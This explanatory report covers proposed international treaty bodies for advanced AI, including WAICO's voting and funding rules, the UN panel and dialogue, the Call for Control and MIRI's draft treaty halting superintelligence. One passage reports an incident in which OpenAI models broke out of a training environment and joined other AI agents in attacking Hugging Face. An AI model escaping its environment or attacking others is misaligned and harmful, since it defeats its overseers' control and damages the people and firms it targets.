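# International Treaty Bodies for Advanced AI: Mandates, Voting, Enforcement and Accountability

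## What a treaty body is, and why governments are discussing one for AI

A treaty body is a standing organ or organisation that states create by treaty to carry that treaty out. Examples include the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 2023, researchers, companies and a number of governments have argued for such a body to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to found an AI organisation in Shanghai, according to Stan (2026) in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. By contrast, the United States administration rejected calls for a legally binding global oversight body in September 2025 and chose voluntary frameworks and domestic rules, according to Fast Company (2025).

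The disagreement stems from a problem much older than AI. When states set up an institution to act for them, they have to give it enough power to be useful and then accept what it does with that power.

### What a treaty creates

A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law on those that consent to it. Each party promises to do or refrain from certain things. Some treaties create only these obligations, while others also set up an organisation with its own staff and budget. Maas and Villalobos (2023) observe in their literature review, *International AI Institutions*, that agreements without an institution rely on shared expectations and reciprocity to get states to comply.

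Companies are normally not parties to treaties, so a state that has promised to limit the training of AI systems must pass its own law to bind the firms on its territory. This step is very important for AI because private firms decide what to build and when to release it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, finds this gap between states and companies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations (UN) text. In the compact, states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

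Most treaty organisations have a similar structure. An assembly of all members, often with one vote each, meets once a year or less, adopts the budget and elects a smaller council. The council, of perhaps fifteen to forty states, meets far more often and makes the decisions that cannot wait for the assembly. A secretariat of permanent staff drafts documents, collects reports from members and, where the treaty provides for inspection, employs the inspectors. Some organisations also have a court or tribunal that rules on what the treaty means. The council and the secretariat hold much of the practical power because they work all year.

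"Treaty body" in the wide sense includes agencies, councils and courts, because they all get their powers from a treaty. Maas and Villalobos use the term more narrowly, for secretariats with a limited job, such as the small support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### How far a body's powers reach

An international body has only the powers its members gave it, a principle international lawyers call conferral. Similarly, if the owners of a block of flats hire a managing agent under a contract to collect service charges and maintain the roof, the agent can do only those things. A treaty body's tasks and powers together make up its mandate. Unlike a national parliament, which can usually take up a new subject when it likes, a treaty body must stay within that mandate.

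The contract does not mention scaffolding, but the agent may hire some because nobody can repair a roof six floors up without it. This is an implied power, one that the founding text omits but the body needs for its tasks. If the agent borrows money in the owners' name to buy the shop next door, it acts ultra vires, beyond the powers conferred.

Accountability is the owners' power over the agent. At the annual meeting, they can demand the accounts, judge whether the agent has done its job, and dismiss it. If an agent publishes its accounts but nobody can dismiss it, it is transparent but only weakly accountable.

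Now suppose that thieves keep stripping lead from the roof, so the agent puts cameras in the stairwell and stores the footage. Some owners will think that keeping the roof in repair requires this, and others will reply that they never agreed to be filmed. This is a competence dispute, a disagreement over whether a body had the power to act and who has the last word on that. Implied powers make such disputes hard to avoid, because no treaty can list every power, which powers are "needed" is a matter of judgement, and the body itself is usually the first to judge.

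### Four questions to ask of any design

Most of what matters about a treaty body is what it may do, who makes its decisions, what happens after a breach, and who can correct it.

A treaty body's mandate may be limited to publishing reports, or it may include inspecting data centres and stopping work inside them. It may also be fixed or open-ended. Under a gradual mandate, obligations or powers can grow over time without a new treaty.

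Treaty bodies can decide by consensus or by some form of majority. Variants include weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, and the double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups. Consensus can delay action, as a meeting in Geneva in November 2026 showed. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and under which any one of them can block a decision. The meeting ended with an agreement to hold two more years of talks, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, although activists noted that most countries supported work toward a treaty. But consensus also ensures that no state is bound by a rule it refused, which makes joining easier for the states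 with most to lose.

A state that breaches a treaty may face only bad publicity, or it may lose something it wants. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point to aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the idea to advanced chips, which a state could not import without a certified regime for regulating AI. A treaty body can also refer a finding of non-compliance to another body that can impose consequences.

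How to correct a treaty body's mistakes gets the least attention in the proposals. Members can amend the treaty, cut the budget or leave, but these options are slow or blunt. Maas and Villalobos describe two designs with more targeted checks. One adds a parliamentary assembly to supervise the regime, and the other has an arbitration board where an AI developer could contest an international alert about its system.

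### Why AI raises the question

Ho and colleagues argue that a state may be unable to manage the risks of AI even on its own territory, because people can use AI products across borders, and accidents and misuse also spread across them. An incident in July 2026 lends this argument some support. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, models from the American company OpenAI broke out of their training environment during an exercise and joined a large group of other AI agents in attacking Hugging Face, another technology firm. The attack lasted days, and Hugging Face was the one to raise the alarm. If the target had been a hospital network in a third country, that country's own AI law would have been little use, because the exercise was taking place elsewhere.

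A powerful state can act in its own interest at other people's expense. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a campaigning essay of June 2026, reports that the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the company Anthropic, which then had to disable both. Users abroad had no part in the decision, whatever the security case for it.

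Governments also fear falling behind. A government that restrains its own developers may only give a rival the lead, and Ho and colleagues expect arguments from national competitiveness to grow stronger as the technology improves. Company heads describe the same problem. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Two rivals may both prefer joint restraint to a race and still race if neither can see what the other is doing. Inspectors could in principle solve this problem, but they could also steal secrets, which is one reason Ho and colleagues call the negotiation of verification "always fraught". Inspections also wouldn't remove the motive to race for a state that prefers winning to joint restraint.

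The rules also become outdated quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force, to show how slowly treaty institutions come into being. At that rate of decline, training costs would fall by a factor of a hundred in four years and roughly 300,000 in eleven, though eleven years is too long to extrapolate reliably.

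Improving algorithms create a problem for any treaty built on a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. Later models reach the same ability with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. A treaty on AI therefore needs a way to change its rules without negotiating a new treaty, and whoever controls that process may be able to use it to expand the treaty body's powers.

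Governments may still not act. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have required a crisis, as when the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second. He writes that at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, governments had neither the appetite nor the money for ambitious institutional change. By 2026 the mood had shifted somewhat. In September, leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination, and Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call in *Statement* but asked for practical solutions. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a bill before the British Parliament would require the government to champion an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity.

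### The first maps of the options

Much of the current debate dates from 2023. That spring, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys the research since then that compares AI with nuclear technology.

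Ho and colleagues, a group from universities and AI companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, list eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern research and the spread of technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. They then judge which functions serve which aims. For reducing geopolitical risk, meaning the race among states, they give an unqualified yes only to monitoring and input control. In 2023 they found little international oversight or certification in operation, and the input controls they cited were export restrictions by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

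Maas and Villalobos reviewed forty-nine proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven models. The four institutions that Ho and colleagues outline fit into those models.

| Model | Usual precedent | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI | Researchers lack the open data that climate science has |
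| Political consensus and norms | G7, G20 | None | Wide membership yields weak agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | WTO, ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | The same organisation, if it monitors compliance | States may never accept such close oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | A response after release may come too late |
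| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | It may draw safety researchers away from AI developers |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative | It may spread dangerous technology along with the useful kind |

Both papers are meant as starting points. Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the most promising one. Maas and Villalobos find most proposals vague about the attributes an institution would need, and they leave open how members should vote and how a mandate should change. They also warn that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much states now prefer to extend existing institutions.

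### One central body or several

Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade, which is largely under the WTO, is near the centralised end, and environmental policy is near the other. A field with several overlapping institutions and none in charge is called a regime complex.

The best reason for a single body is that it can close gaps and settle contradictions between rules. The ozone treaty encouraged industry to replace the substances it was phasing out with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments corrected this only with a much later amendment. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of any central authority over environmental treaties. They contrast the WTO, whose rules carry such weight that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them, though some may object to a trade body having that much influence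 outside trade. When there are several bodies, a state can also choose the most lenient one, a practice known as forum shopping. If the aim is to stop a dangerous kind of AI training everywhere, one lenient body may be enough to defeat it.

The best reason to create several institutions instead of one is that more states may take part. Powerful states that would refuse a comprehensive package may sign parts of it, whereas Cihon and colleagues argue that a single institution probably has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. Negotiations also take longer with more parties. In 1947, nineteen countries negotiated a 26% tariff cut in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to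 a 38% cut. The Carnegie Endowment adds that separate institutions can divide the work, each with the members its task requires.

AI institutions have not divided the work well so far. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred of them, which found that they were concentrated in Europe and that their functions differed little. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives and a hundred belonged to none.

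*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a different objection, that overlapping institutions govern only commercial AI, while opposed security blocs control strategic AI. If so, no arrangement of committees will help much. But commercial and strategic AI are not so clearly separate. Chesterman recalls the public quarrel in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over military use of Claude, a general-purpose model also sold to civilians.

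Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could cover only high-risk applications or only large-scale computing. Such a narrow body looks like the stronger design for policing a limit on training. They also think that locking in a bad structure could be worse than fragmentation, since the public failure of a flagship institution might discredit better proposals that came later. As precautions, they suggest periodic renegotiation, expansion in modules, and sunset clauses, under which powers lapse unless members renew them.

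## The Shanghai organisation and the United Nations proposals of 2026

Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO's remit covers nearly all civilian AI, but its listed functions include no inspections or penalties, which makes it almost the opposite of the narrow, strict institution that Cihon and colleagues suggest. Two months later, a different group of leaders issued a public statement that included a call for an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but so far this is only a proposal.

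### What WAICO may do

China proposed the organisation, known as WAICO, in July 2025. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has examined its agreement article by article. Article 2 gives four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and deal jointly with its risks. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, help them build capacity, encourage joint research and open-source development, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. It is also supposed to align and coordinate its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

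This last function leaves the most room for WAICO's powers to grow. Magliveras imagines WAICO issuing legally binding principles and guidelines without any further treaty. None of the functions he lists expressly includes a power to bind, so the organisation would probably have to claim it as an implied power. A member that disagreed would have little recourse. Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a commentary on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published, says that members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Unless the members agreed on an outside procedure, WAICO's own decision-making council would therefore in practice decide how far the organisation's powers extend.

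In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a much stronger version of WAICO that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. States would first agree a framework convention and then add protocols, so that obligations grow as consensus allows. A shared computing consortium and a facility for evaluating frontier models would each have a separate protocol with its own voting rules. This gradual mandate is fairly cautious, because a state normally chooses whether to join each protocol. The states with the most dangerous systems could therefore decline the protocols that matter most.

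### Votes, money and exit

WAICO has two permanent organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Each member has one vote in the Council, which meets in plenary session every year and can set up subsidiary bodies. Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must be present. Members try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members, and that a single vote could do so in an organisation of three. Both figures are one too low if everyone present votes. With 20 members present, two-thirds is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. With two present, two-thirds is 1.3, so it needs both. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained and the rules, as is common, did not count abstainers as voting. The following thresholds assume no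 abstentions.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to carry at bare quorum | Votes to carry with full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With 38 members, 18 states could therefore decide for all of them when attendance is poor. No state has a veto, so China can be outvoted. Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence, because much depends on who prepares the decisions. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. The agreement asks for regional balance in choosing the Council's chair and the Secretariat's staff but does not require the regions to take turns. It does not create a standing body of independent scientists, which is an odd omission for an organisation that is supposed to help align technical standards. Member governments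 without their own experts may have to rely on what the Secretariat or better-equipped members tell them.

The finances raise a similar concern. Members pay annual contributions on a scale derived from the Universal Postal Union, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and Article 9 rules out any that would distort the organisation's purposes. But Sytnik finds no cap on what one donor may give, no compulsory public register of donations and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. An AI company could in principle pay for a large part of a programme on AI standards if the Council agreed.

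A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice under Article 17, though it still owes any unpaid contributions. It is less clear how members can amend the agreement, since neither Magliveras nor Sytnik describes an amendment clause. How safe it is to join depends a lot on that rule. If two-thirds of the Council could amend the treaty for everyone, a state might be bound by terms it had not ratified for at least a year before it could leave. If every member had to agree, the written mandate would be hard to change, and there would be more pressure to stretch it by interpretation.

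### Who has joined

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states. Signing did not yet bind them to the treaty. Under Article 15, it enters into force after only three ratifications, which allows a quick start but could leave WAICO with very few members for some time.

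China's foreign ministry said on 9 November 2026 that China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree accepting it. Unless a third state had ratified by then, in addition to China and Russia, that can only be the date of the decree.

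No G7 or EU country has signed. Seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO proves to be more than a Chinese project. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June and became a founding member of WAICO in July, so it will be an early test of whether a state can belong to both. WAICO's rules allow this, but the US government has drafted a warning that states joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition.

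### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond to it. The Secretary-General recommends experts for the Panel after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Because a resolution created both bodies, they are not treaty bodies and cannot bind states or companies.

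The idea came partly from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an advisory body to the Secretary-General (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel published its preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations and of growing harm to women and children. Hickok and colleagues, who work for an advocacy group that had pressed for such a panel, see the two bodies as signs of growing international agreement. Magliveras is much less impressed, and points out that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI and that no treaty is under discussion there.

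Still, the Dialogue has reached countries that other forums missed. Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Panel is also useful without legal force, because if governments ever negotiate limits on AI systems, they will need an account of the risks that comes from neither a developer nor a rival government. Magliveras expects WAICO to seek influence here too: it could take part in the Dialogue as an organisation in its own right, and its rules could become a starting point if the Panel ever had to draft a legal text.

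### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest existing comparison to a treaty body backed by obligations is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and separate from the EU. The convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also creates a Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of the states that have joined.

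The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments and help parties settle disputes amicably. Parties report to it on what they have done. It has no inspectors and cannot impose sanctions, and national authorities remain responsible for supervising AI systems. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the Conference cannot add to any party's obligations by a vote.

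The European convention places legal duties on states but gives their common body, the Conference, little power to act on them. WAICO's members take on few comparable duties, but two-thirds of those voting can make decisions for an organisation with a budget, a secretariat and a long list of tasks. A government worried about a body widening its own authority therefore has more reason to read WAICO's rules closely, even though the European text looks stricter.

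Magliveras, writing after the Shanghai signing, reports that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a June 2025 proposal for the EU to conclude the convention as a bloc.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement on the most capable AI systems. Its 22 signatories that day were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states (Finland had two). It remained open for signature. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI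 models*). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the statement, although all three had also signed the WAICO agreement.

The leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

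Exploring an institution is a smaller commitment than negotiating one, and "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. The statement asks only that UN members build on existing international mechanisms, which could lead to a body inside or outside the UN, although Hindustan Times describes the proposed institution as one under the UN framework.

The power to convene states is the most original part. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help, at which special rules apply. Unlike a compute threshold, it does not become outdated as algorithms improve. But testing for it normally requires a working system, so the dangerous model may already exist by the time states meet, and the company that built it may be the only one that knows. The third request therefore depends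 heavily on the first two, independent testing and shared incident reports. Without them, the institution would have to wait for a developer or its home government to report that a threshold had been crossed.

The statement also leaves open who sets the thresholds and whether the assembled states could order a pause or only exchange views. An institution that only convenes states needs little protection against overreach. If it also set the thresholds, it would have some influence over when a crisis begins, and members would probably want a vote on any change to the thresholds.

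A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, argues in IPS Journal that the proposal should go further and include mandatory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. The model is the review system of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, in which members approve an assessment of each country by "consensus minus one". Everyone but one must agree, so the country under review cannot block a critical report on its own. This would be a useful compromise between unanimity and majority voting for an AI body, although a country with one ally could still block a report.

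### Bridgetown and the Paris Call

At an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a broader proposal, a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he urged member states to develop the framework within a year.

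A year is very short for negotiating a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The deadline is more realistic if the framework is voluntary, but states would still have to decide who carries out the independent oversight and on what authority.

The host, Barbados's prime minister Mia Mottley, made the most specific demand in Bridgetown. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. The switch would work through contracts and national law and require no new organisation. It would let Barbados stop using a dangerous product, but it would not stop anyone abroad from using the same model to attack a Barbadian bank.

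The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security, in a video message. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. This resembles the aviation arrangement described by Ho and colleagues, in which the penalty is exclusion. It would put real pressure on companies if enough large economies took part, but would do little about systems that developers use only internally. The summit's own Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of the processors that run AI.

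### Where the main powers stand

At the Geneva Dialogue in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded, is mainly about development and access. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Xi also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* reads as a rebuke to Washington.

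Magliveras gives the EU's own binding rules, in the AI Act, as one reason why it will not join WAICO. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for Control, which puts the Commission behind exploring a new institution, but not all member states have followed. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands were among the original signatories, while France has promoted its own text.

The United States has a more serious argument against a new body than the complaint about heavy regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Frontier systems have surprised even their developers. Standards written now could require the wrong tests, and a national regulator could correct them sooner than an international body, which would need its members' agreement. Several members of the Security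 Council also worried that its work might encroach on UN agencies already dealing with AI. A new organisation could add to the confusion over who is responsible, and it might struggle to find the right people to run it. IPS Journal, which favours a new body, points out that the Basel Committee on banking works because it brings together officials with similar jobs, and that few governments have an AI ministry.

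These arguments are strongest against detailed binding standards. They are weaker against independent testing and incident reporting, which help people understand the technology and which governments could introduce first. IPS Journal also notes that states have created institutions quickly when they wanted to, such as the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. For now, an AI institution would lack the two countries it most needs, the United States and China. Neither signed the Call for Control, and no one could inspect the developers on their territory without their consent. The two governments announced their own AI dialogue in late September and are reportedly working on an emergency mechanism. If this effort succeeds, it could reduce the risk of a crisis between them sooner than any new organisation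 would, but Barbados and most other countries would have no vote in it.

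## The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would jointly run a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They offer the text as an illustration and concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept it. The draft is still useful to readers who do not share MIRI's fears, because it contains specific rules on voting, inspection and exit, which Maas and Villalobos found vague in most proposals.

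### Two governments and a technical staff

The agreement has two organs, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with the United States and China as its only members and acts by consensus, so each can block the other. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body for up to two four-year terms. The Council can recall the Director-General, and its members pay the whole regular budget.

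The technical body has seven divisions. Five of them track chips and chip factories, check what owners do with their chips, classify AI research, collect intelligence and test models. The other two handle administration and law. The body coordinates inspections more than it conducts them. It must also pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, which each run their own verification.

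Other states can join, but the draft creates no assembly in which they could vote. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, and it must invite all of them to a review conference every three years. Their only permanent place is in the division that classifies research, where each party has a representative, but the draft sets no voting rule for that division. The Council could admit more members if the United States and China both agreed, though MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 allows that it may never do so.

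### Limits on training and chips

The draft agreement lets developers train models without approval below 10²² FLOP, requires approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of these models are already public, so nobody can prevent people from using them, but states can try to prevent large improvements.

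The draft sets a low limit on training computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted amount. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that pose systemic risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set the computation limit low enough to allow for some improvement in algorithms.

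To get a mid-sized training run approved, a developer must show the technical body its code and training data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must then each give written approval at the site. Either can refuse, and the draft sets no deadline. The technical body can order a pause later if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exemptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

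These limits depend on controlling the hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States have 120 days to find and register such clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which implies about ten weeks to reach 10²³. The chip rule therefore supports the outright ban much more than the approval requirement, which a patient developer could evade by using unmonitored chips.

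Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect. The agreement relies on sales records, informants and each state's own police to find these smaller sites. At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and power measurements or rerun a sample of the computations. They could also require slow cables between chips, which are good enough for running an existing model but not for large-scale training. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Military and intelligence facilities may get less intrusive inspections. The two governments probably wouldn't consent otherwise, but this weakens the checks where a state would most naturally hide a secret project.

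Policing the use of existing models is harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, which made monitoring easier. That judgement is now over a year old, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious harm without anyone starting a new training run.

### How a threshold changes

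Suppose a Brazilian company is halfway through an approved training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The technical body tests some recent models and finds that runs of this size now produce much more dangerous systems. The Director-General wants to lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Only the technical body can propose this change, through its Director-General. Either Council member can veto it, but it is unclear what happens if neither responds. Under Article III, the Director-General "proposes" changes, which suggests that they need approval before taking effect. Under Article XIV, the technical body "may change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that changes apply until a member vetoes them. If the US government is preoccupied with an election and does not respond, the old limit stays in force under the first reading but is replaced under the second.

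If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower the limit immediately. Brazil must then stop the company's run, since the draft has no general exemption for runs already under way. The new limit lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The draft does not prohibit the Director-General from reissuing the order on the thirty-first day, though a government that had just refused to approve it would presumably use its veto.

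Brazil has no vote and cannot opt out. It can raise a concern under the dispute procedure, but the Council that approved the limit would also decide the dispute. Its best chance of blocking the change is to persuade the United States or China to veto it. Scholefield and colleagues describe a more open arrangement, proposed by Miotti and Wasil, in which all parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

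The draft agreement makes leaving slow and difficult. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it could face military action if it seemed to be pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could restart the race. They point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. But the barriers also leave an ordinary member with little defence against a Council that misuses its powers.

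The Council can also amend the agreement. It must send the proposal and its reasons to all parties, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members reach consensus. The United States and China could therefore add obligations for every other member, or lift the ban and build superintelligence together. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to weaken the limits. The rule lets either government block such a change, but gives no protection if both want it.

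### From a suspicion to military force

Suppose a member's intelligence service notices a warehouse in another member state using as much power as a data centre. The first government notifies the second, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the first government can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

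Both Council members must approve the inspection. The host then has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser must both accept the inspectors. A guilty host could use this rule to stall, although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

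Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take necessary and proportionate action, including a strike, without the Council's permission. Except in urgent cases, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards. A single government can therefore decide to launch an air strike, even though an inspection requires two governments to agree. If the United States or China carries out the strike, it can also block any finding that the strike was unjustified.

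Article II makes force easier to justify because it treats unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. This would apply even if the Director-General had lowered the limit only a week before. The proportionality requirement should rule out a strike on a university that broke a limit through carelessness, but the attacker also makes the first judgement about whether a strike is proportionate.

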